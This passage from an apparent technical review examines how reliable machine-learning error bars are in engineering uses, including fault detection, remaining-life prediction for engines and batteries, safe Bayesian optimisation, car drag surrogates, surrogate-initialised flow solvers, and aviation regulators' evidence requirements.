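In *Bayesian convolutional neural network models for uncertainty-aware bearing fault detection*, Mostafavi and Friedmann recommend repeating the test, gathering more data, or falling back on maintenance at fixed intervals when the network is uncertain. Their network diagnosed 86% of test cases correctly when it had to answer every time. They illustrate its uncertainty with three cases, too few to show whether the uncertain diagnoses are wrong more often.

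A more complicated error estimate may not be better. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) combined three models and derived several measures of uncertainty from them. The plain confidence score of one logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, was a better guide to which diagnoses to withhold than any of these measures.

### Predicting how long a machine will last

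Remaining useful life is the time until a machine's wear passes a failure limit, measured for example in flights or battery charging cycles. *Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty quantification in remaining useful life prediction* (Ochella, Dinmohammadi and Shafiee, 2024) lists four sources of uncertainty in predicting it: the machine's present condition, its future use, the model, and the way a method combines these. Uncertainty about future use does not arise with a surrogate for a simulation. An airline may move an engine to hotter and dustier routes next year, and the sensor data collected so far would not reflect that decision.

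The error bar helps decide when to service an engine. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) suggests servicing an engine when, for example, it has more than a 5% chance of having fewer than 10 cycles left. If the network predicts 30 cycles with σ = 5, that chance is about 0.003%, and the engine can keep flying. If σ is 15 for the same prediction, the chance is 9%, and the engine should be serviced.

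Sharma trained a network on four sets of simulated engines to predict both remaining life and the variance of that prediction, and reports that the 95% intervals contained the true life for 93.5% to 95.2% of the engines. This coverage is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. On the simplest set, the average σ was 8.4 cycles, which gives intervals of about ±16 cycles, but the root mean square error was 16.2 cycles. If errors of that size were normally distributed, only about 69% would fall inside those intervals. Coverage near 95% would require σ to be far larger for the badly predicted engines than for the rest.

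Sharma's maintenance test used the predicted life without its error bars, classing an engine as due for service if the prediction was 30 cycles or less. This caught 24 of the 25 engines that needed service and raised three false alarms among the other 75. The predictions were most accurate close to failure, with an error of about 5 cycles, partly because training gave those cases extra weight. A rule based on the prediction alone may therefore be good enough near the end of an engine's life, when sensors register the wear clearly.

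Nemani and colleagues compared several kinds of error bar on batteries and engines. They trained models on 41 battery cells to predict total life from early charging cycles. The table shows the typical error on test cells similar to the training cells and on cells that differ considerably from them. The calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed coverage. The spectral-normalised process is the network with a Gaussian process as its last layer and limits on its weights.

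| Method | Error, similar cells (cycles) | Calibration error | Error, different cells (cycles) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 15 | 137 | 10.5% | 184 | 9.8% |
| Dropout | 150 | 24.4% | 195 | 22.6% |
| Spectral-normalised process | 148 | 21.5% | 259 | 9.3% |
| Gaussian process | 141 | 6.9% | 407 | 8.0% |

The Gaussian process predicted the different cells worst, with almost three times its earlier error, but its error bars widened enough to keep the calibration error low, so an engineer would have known not to rely on those predictions. Dropout was overconfident on all the sets. The ensemble's error bars were wider than necessary, which Nemani and colleagues consider safer than overconfidence when a battery's failure is dangerous.

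On jet engines, the ensemble's error bars tended to be too narrow instead. *A Benchmark on Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Learning Prognostics* (2023) describes the data, which come from a simulator fed with conditions recorded on real flights. Nemani and colleagues trained on six engines and tested on three. The ensemble predicted best, with errors of 5 to 9 cycles, but its calibration error was 6% on one engine and 15% on the other two. An operator can't assume that a method that gives cautious error bars on one kind of machine will do so on another.

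### Batteries from another source

Conformal intervals can perform badly on batteries that are new to the model. In *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026), coverage fell to 28.6% when the researchers applied intervals for battery health to cells from a different domain. The paper also cites an independent study by Gül on other datasets, in which coverage fell from 90.3% to 22.1% after a change in operating conditions. Coverage fell much less for the car body styles, where it stayed above 90%.

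*Conformalized Transfer Learning for Li-ion Battery State of Health Forecasting* (2026) reports a more favourable result on simulated batteries. The researchers trained the network to give similar internal features to cells from different manufacturing and operating conditions, and its intervals on unseen cells exceeded their target coverage. They have not yet tested the method on measured ageing data, which contain noise and variation that the simulation leaves out.

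Predicted failure rates can also be wrong for a new battery chemistry. *Discrete proportional-hazards modelling of lithium-ion battery end of life under interval inspection* (2026) estimates the chance that a cell reaches the end of its life between one inspection and the next. For cells with nickel-manganese-cobalt cathodes, which the researchers had left out of training, the average prediction was 7.4% per interval and the observed rate was 2.6%. For nickel-cobalt-aluminium cells, the average prediction was 10.2% and the observed rate was 7.1%. A model with errors this large can still rank the riskiest cells correctly, so an operator could use it to decide which cells to inspect first, but not how many replacements to order.

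The researchers held out each of six sources in turn and recalibrated the predictions on some labelled cells from the held-out source. This improved the per-interval predictions for all six sources but worsened the predictions of failure by a fixed date for one of them. An operator who plans replacements for a fixed date should therefore recalibrate and test the probability of failure by that date, which requires cells of the new type that have already been followed to the end of their lives.

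## What a model with reliable error bars can be trusted to do

In design work, as in maintenance, error bars need to be more reliable when a mistake would be more serious. The table lists five uses of a surrogate, starting with the one where mistakes are usually least serious.

| Use | What the error bar must get right | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting candidates | Roughly the right size and order | The search wastes tests or overlooks a region |
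| Choosing which candidates get a true evaluation | Larger where the errors are larger | The engineer checks the wrong designs |
| Keeping a search within safety limits | Intervals that contain the truth for every setting and every step | A test damages the machine |
| Skipping a true evaluation | The right size for designs near the limit | A design that breaks the limit goes ahead |
| Serving as evidence for a finished design | The right size for that one design, including the simulation's own error | The product fails in service |

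The order can change from project to project. Wrongly skipping a simulation costs little if the engineer will test a prototype anyway.

### A stress limit and two error bars

Suppose the stress in a bracket must stay below 250 megapascals (MPa), and a surrogate predicts 230 MPa. If the standard deviation of its prediction error, σ, is 10 MPa, the limit is two standard deviations above the prediction, and the chance of exceeding it is about 2%. If the true σ is 30 MPa, the limit is two thirds of a standard deviation away, and the chance of exceeding it rises to about 25%. An engineer who approves 100 such brackets because the surrogate returned σ = 10 MPa expects about two to exceed the limit, but about 25 will.

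The engineer can turn σ into a safety margin by accepting only predictions at least 2σ below the 250 MPa limit. This allows predictions up to 230 MPa when σ is 10 MPa, but only up to 190 MPa when σ is 30 MPa.

Whether a bracket needs a simulation also depends on the cost of a failure. Simulating is worthwhile if

chance of exceeding the limit × cost of a failure > cost of a simulation,

assuming that the simulation would reveal the problem and that fixing it costs little. With σ = 10, a failure has to cost at least 44 times as much as a simulation. With σ = 30, four times is enough. If a failure costs 20 times as much, an engineer with the understated σ skips a simulation that was worth running. An overstated σ leads to unnecessary simulations, which waste computing time but don't let a weak bracket through.

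### Choosing what to test

A wrong suggestion uses up one test in a search, and its result corrects the surrogate. Moderate errors in σ therefore did little harm in the searches that Foldager and colleagues ran. Choosing which candidates to test requires only ranking them, which a badly calibrated model can still do.

In *GPU Forecasters*, for example, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the speed of short programs that run on graphics processors (GPUs). Testing such a program means compiling it, running it and checking its output, and compiling alone can take tens of seconds. For each program, the model assigned probabilities to eight ranges of speed-up relative to a reference version. The largest probability is the model's confidence.

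The tests covered 480 programs from six tasks. The table shows how close an engineer would get to the best available speed-up by running only the top-ranked programs, averaged over budgets from 1% to 50% of the programs. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of forecasts that were correct.

| Model | Share of the best speed-up found | Calibration error |
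|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 93% | 62 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 48 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 80% | 40 points |

The model that ranked the programs best had the worst calibration but the smallest average forecast error, so accuracy seems to have mattered more than calibration for ranking. Khan and colleagues then trained the smallest model with a reward for correct and well-calibrated forecasts. Its calibration error fell by 11 points, but the share of the speed-up it found rose by 2 points, less than the variation between repeated runs.

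The trained model also guided a live search, which generated four times as many programs as an ordinary search and ran only the quarter with the highest forecasts, so both used the same number of GPU tests. The search with the model found a faster program on three of the six tasks and tied on one. It finished 5% and 7% behind on the other two, where both searches had almost stopped improving.

Khan and colleagues also propose running a program only when the model is unsure. GPT-OSS-20B's confidence would help somewhat with this even before training. Its high-confidence forecasts missed the true speed-up by less than 0.5 times the reference speed on average, and its low-confidence forecasts missed by more than 2 times the reference speed. Training that rewarded only correct forecasts weakened the link between confidence and accuracy, while adding a reward for calibration made it stronger than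 it was before training. But the live search used only the ranking, so it doesn't show how many wrong forecasts the deferral rule would accept.

An engineer can also use error bars to pick the designs that most need checking, though this gave Tangsali and colleagues only a modest improvement on their cars.

### Searches that must respect a limit

Many searches have a limit to meet as well as a result to improve. An engineer might want the lightest bracket whose stress stays below 250 MPa. In constrained Bayesian optimisation, one surrogate predicts the weight and another the stress, and a common score for a candidate is

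expected improvement in weight × chance that the stress is below the limit.

The search may still test brackets that break the limit. Such a test uses an evaluation on an unusable design, but the result helps the surrogate predict where the limit lies.

An understated σ makes this search too conservative near the limit. A light bracket with a predicted stress of 270 MPa has a 25% chance of meeting the limit if σ is 30 MPa, but only a 2% chance if σ is 10 MPa. If the model reports 10 when the correct value is 30, the bracket's score is 11 times too low. Lighter brackets usually carry more stress, so the best design tends to lie close to the limit, where these errors matter most.

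Safe Bayesian optimisation is for searches in which every test must respect the limit. For example, an engineer tuning the controller of a real press can't let the stress in its frame exceed 250 MPa even once. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, distinguish this from cases where a few failures are acceptable, such as when testing a robot that can fall over without damage. For those cases, they recommend methods that tolerate some failures, because these can explore more freely.

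The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, from 2015. For the press, it would work as follows:

1. Start from a few controller settings that the engineer knows to be safe.
2. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for the stress at every setting.
3. Call a new setting safe if the upper end of the interval at a setting already known to be safe, plus the largest possible rise in stress between the two, stays below the limit.
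4. Among the safe settings, keep those that could be the best and those whose test could prove further settings safe.
5. Test the one with the widest interval, update the surrogate and repeat.

Suppose the stress can change by at most 5 MPa per unit of the setting. If the upper end of the error bar at one safe setting is 235 MPa, every setting within 3 units of it is safe too.

### How a fixed multiplier breaks the guarantee

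The guarantee holds only if the intervals contain the true stress at every setting and every step. A β of 2 doesn't ensure this even when σ is correct, because each test at the edge of the safe region, where μ + 2σ equals the limit, has a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. After ten such tests with independent errors, the chance of at least one violation is 21%. If σ is a third of its correct value, that chance rises to about 95%.

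The proofs therefore use a larger β. One standard formula for step t is

β_t = B + R √(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here B is an upper limit on the complexity of the true function, as measured by the kernel, and R describes the size of the noise. The quantity γ_{t−1} is the most that t − 1 evaluations could reveal about the function, and δ is the chance of failure the user accepts. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that with exact measurements, setting β = B guarantees that every test is safe.

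In practice, engineers rarely use such formulas. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of set β to a fixed value such as 2, 3 or 4, or used some other shortcut, which removes the guarantee. They tested β = 2 in favourable conditions, with a Gaussian process whose kernel matched the true functions exactly. For each of 100 random functions, they generated 10,000 sets of noisy results and checked whether the intervals contained the whole function. On average, the intervals failed to do so for 27% of the sets. The failure rate varied so much between functions that β = 2 must have been enough almost every time for some and almost never for others.

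They then ran SafeOpt with β = 2 on one function 10,000 times, and in 2,862 of those runs it tested at least one unsafe setting. The rate was high partly because they set the limit close to the function's average value, which made a large part of the range unsafe. The functions in the first experiment had a complexity of 10, so the formula would have set β above 10 instead of 2.

Even with the right formula, the engineer has to know B. Fiedler and colleagues found that a search with a valid β stayed safe and performed well when they supplied a correct B, but setting B too low led to significant violations. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive B from what engineers usually know about a machine. They conclude that SafeOpt and similar methods can't at present be made reliably safe in practice while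 they depend on B.

Their alternative determines which settings are safe from the largest possible slope of the function and the largest possible measurement error, and assumes that the engineer knows both. Suppose a test of the press measured 230 MPa, the measurement is off by at most 2 MPa, and the slope is at most 5 MPa per unit. All settings within (250 − 230 − 2)/5 = 3.6 units are then safe, whatever the surrogate predicts. The engineer uses the error bars only to choose which safe setting to test next, so can choose β freely. On synthetic functions, this method did very well compared with other SafeOpt variants.

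The slope limit has to come from physics or detailed simulation, because estimating it during the search would require tests that are already safe. An engineer who sets it too low loses the guarantee, but it's easier to judge how fast a stress can change than how complex a function is under a kernel.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) reports that most practical applications set the multiplier β to a constant such as 2 or 3, which often invalidates the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. The review adds that safety also depends heavily on the kernel settings, and that badly chosen ones have caused violations. Most safe methods also assume that noise is the same size everywhere and has no extreme values, according to Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*.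 Their method drops both assumptions, and they tried it on a simulated robot arm.

All these methods use Gaussian processes. An engineer using a network's σ(x) instead would have to find a suitable β by experiment, and those experiments could break the limit that the search must never break. Of the five uses, this one has the least support for relying on a network's error bars.

### Skipping the simulation for some cars

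When a design only has to meet a target, a prediction interval can show whether it does without a simulation. *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* proposes a rule for doing this with car drag. A car passes if its whole interval lies below the target and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the target lies inside the interval, the surrogate's prediction isn't precise enough to decide, and the engineer simulates the car. The paper does not test the rule in a design project.

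For each car, the network predicts a middle estimate of the drag and two values that the true drag should fall below 5% and 95% of the time. To correct the interval between those two values, the researchers split 400 simulated cars into five groups and trained a network on four groups at a time. They used the errors on the group left out to decide how far to move each end of the interval outwards, then trained a final network on all 400 cars. The intervals should contain the true drag for 90% of cars. On 50 test cars, they did so for 42 (84%) before the correction and 47 (94%) after it.

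On average, the corrected intervals for the drag coefficient were 0.023 wide, although the middle estimate missed by only 0.005. The wider the intervals, the fewer simulations the rule saves. The reported accuracy implies that the test cars' drag coefficients had a standard deviation of about 0.018. If the predictions followed a normal distribution and the target were the average drag, about half the cars would still go to the simulator. If the target were one standard deviation lower, about 31% would go to the simulator, 65% would fail without a simulation, and 4% would pass without one.

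The 4% are the cars that the engineer would build based on the surrogate alone, and the 90% coverage guarantees little about them. The method aims to leave at most 5% of all cars with a drag above the upper end of their interval, and in the worst case those could include every car that passed. This is unlikely if the errors are similar for all cars, because fewer than 5% of the passing cars would then miss the target. It is more likely if an optimiser produced the candidates, since it favours cars whose drag the surrogate underestimates.

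Rejecting the 65% is much safer, because a wrongly rejected car is a lost opportunity, while a wrongly accepted one fails its target. An engineer could therefore let the surrogate reject cars on its own but simulate every car it passes, which would add only 4% of the cars to the simulator's queue.

The same paper also provides intervals for the pressure at each surface point, so that an engineer can see which parts of a car need checking. The intervals contained 90% of the true values across all the cars combined, but less than 90% on 15 of the 50 cars. Calibrating on whole cars instead of pooled points reduced that number to six and made the intervals 13% wider. An engineer should still simulate any shape far from the training and calibration cars.

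### Letting a solver finish the calculation

An engineer can avoid relying on the surrogate's accuracy by using its prediction only as the starting point for a conventional calculation. Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for the airflow around wings in *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries*.

A flow solver looks for values of density, speed and pressure in every cell that satisfy the equations of the flow. The residual R(U) measures how far a set of values U is from satisfying them, and at the solution it is zero. Newton's method improves U step by step:

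J s = −R(U), then U_new = U + λs.

The matrix J describes how the residual changes when the values change, s is the correction, and λ is a step length of at most 1.

Calculating √2 is a small example. The residual is x² − 2, and J is 2x. Starting from the guess 1.4, one step gives 1.41429 and a second gives 1.41421356, which is correct to eight decimal places. Starting from 100, it takes ten steps to get that far. If the method converges, the starting point changes only the amount of work. In a flow calculation, a poor start can make the solver stall or diverge, so a good prediction also makes the solver more dependable.

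The solver can compute the residual for any design without knowing the right answer. Unlike a learned σ(x), the residual doesn't depend on whether the design resembles the training data. If the solver hasn't brought the residual close to zero, the engineer knows that the calculation has failed and can run the solver again from a standard starting point.

Lei and colleagues tested the method on 16,399 flow cases with wing sections taken from earlier optimisation runs. By their distance measure, 99.6% of these shapes were further from the training data than almost any training shape was from the others. In 96.75% of cases, the solver reduced the residual within 12 seconds to a hundred-millionth of its value for a uniform flow. On 200 cases, the solver took a median of 1.8 seconds when started from the network's prediction and 10.1 seconds when started from a uniform flow, a 5.8-fold speed-up.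 The 95th-percentile error in the drag coefficient fell from 0.0047 for the network alone to 0.0000024 for the full method.

A worse network mainly made the solver slower. With about 1,000 training examples, 1% of the full set, the solver's median time was 2.9 seconds, still less than a third of its time from a uniform start. On three-dimensional wings with about 3.5 million cells, the median time fell from 472 seconds to 89, and 1,081 of 1,085 cases reached a looser residual target.

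The researchers also used the bare network to optimise designs, and two of its errors show why its predictions need checking. For one wing section, it predicted a pitching moment of −0.09181, just inside the limit of −0.092, but the solver gave −0.09226, which breaks the limit. For a Mars drone wing, far outside the training data, it predicted negative drag for one candidate. Four of six optimisation runs with the bare network produced acceptable designs, compared with all six when the solver finished each calculation.

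Correcting every candidate still takes solver time, so Lei and colleagues also tried having the network rank all the candidates in each round and the solver finish the calculation for only the top four. In the first design task, this cut the optimisation time from 14.1 hours to 0.8, a 17-fold reduction, compared with 6.7-fold when the solver corrected every candidate. The final designs had a drag coefficient 0.00027 higher than with full correction. On the Mars wing, the ratio of lift to drag was about 4% lower. The network's ranking errors made the designs somewhat worse, but the engineer never relied on an unchecked value.

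For designs that a suitable solver can handle, this removes most of the need for a calibrated error bar. It doesn't apply to laboratory experiments, which give a solver no equations to work on. It probably wouldn't help much with crash simulations either, because they must follow the impact through time instead of finding one steady state. It also saves far less computing time than using the surrogate alone. If a 5.8-fold reduction carried over to the steady car simulations of Qiu and colleagues, each car would take about 16 core-hours instead of 90. An engineer with thousands of candidates would still need the surrogate to choose which ones to calculate.

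### Evidence for a finished design

A finished design also has to work outside the simulation. The surrogate's σ estimates only the error of its prediction relative to the simulation, and even a fully converged flow solution contains the errors of its turbulence model. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether those equations describe the real product well enough.

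Suppose stress simulations of brackets typically differ from measured stresses by 8 MPa. For the bracket predicted at 230 MPa with σ = 10, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 8²) = 12.8 MPa if the two errors are independent. The chance of exceeding 250 MPa is then 5.9% instead of 2.3%. If the engineer simulates the bracket and again gets 230, only the 8 MPa simulation error remains, and the chance falls to 0.6%.

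One simulation, which is all a finished design needs, therefore cuts the risk to about a tenth. Relying on the surrogate alone would require its error bar to be right for that particular design, which calibration on other designs can't establish. The case for relying on the surrogate alone is stronger when a company has to approve hundreds of low-risk variants. The company could then audit a sample of the selected designs with true evaluations, as Ma and Zhao do.

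### What official bodies ask for

The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, makes a similar distinction between checked and unchecked predictions. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that the evidence for an AI system should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on its output. If an organisation fully and independently verifies a tool's outputs, the tool may not need formal qualification. If the organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

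Under this principle, a surrogate that only picks shapes for the simulator might need no qualification, while one that replaces the final stress calculation would. EASA also lists questions that authorities should ask applicants, including what the limits of the system's operating conditions are, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme cases, and how the operator will notice that the data have changed. Error bars can help answer these, since an engineer can report coverage within the stated conditions and test whether σ flags inputs outside them. But the paper sets no required coverage and doesn't mention error bars. An earlier joint report, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, covers the subject in more depth, and parts of its safety assessment deal with unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty estimation.

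ASME, the US society of mechanical engineers, runs groups on the credibility of simulations. Its *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists one for machine learning, VVUQ 70, alongside those for fluid flow, medical devices and airframes. According to ASME's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models*, Joshua Kaizer, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who chairs the society's subcommittee on AI, has presented a framework for assessing the credibility of machine-learned models. ASME's *AI for Heterogeneous Materials Design, Discovery, and Manufacturing I* summarises a separate conference paper that proposes a risk-based assessment, modelled on draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, for both simulations and machine-learning surrogates.

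The European aviation rules for AI are still proposals. In November 2025, EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September paper doesn't list one among its recent work. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third version of its technical guidance, which extends to more kinds of AI and to systems that act with little human supervision. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its earlier guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product. A manufacturer that wants to rely on a surrogate's error bars will therefore probably have to agree with the regulator on what evidence is enough for each project.
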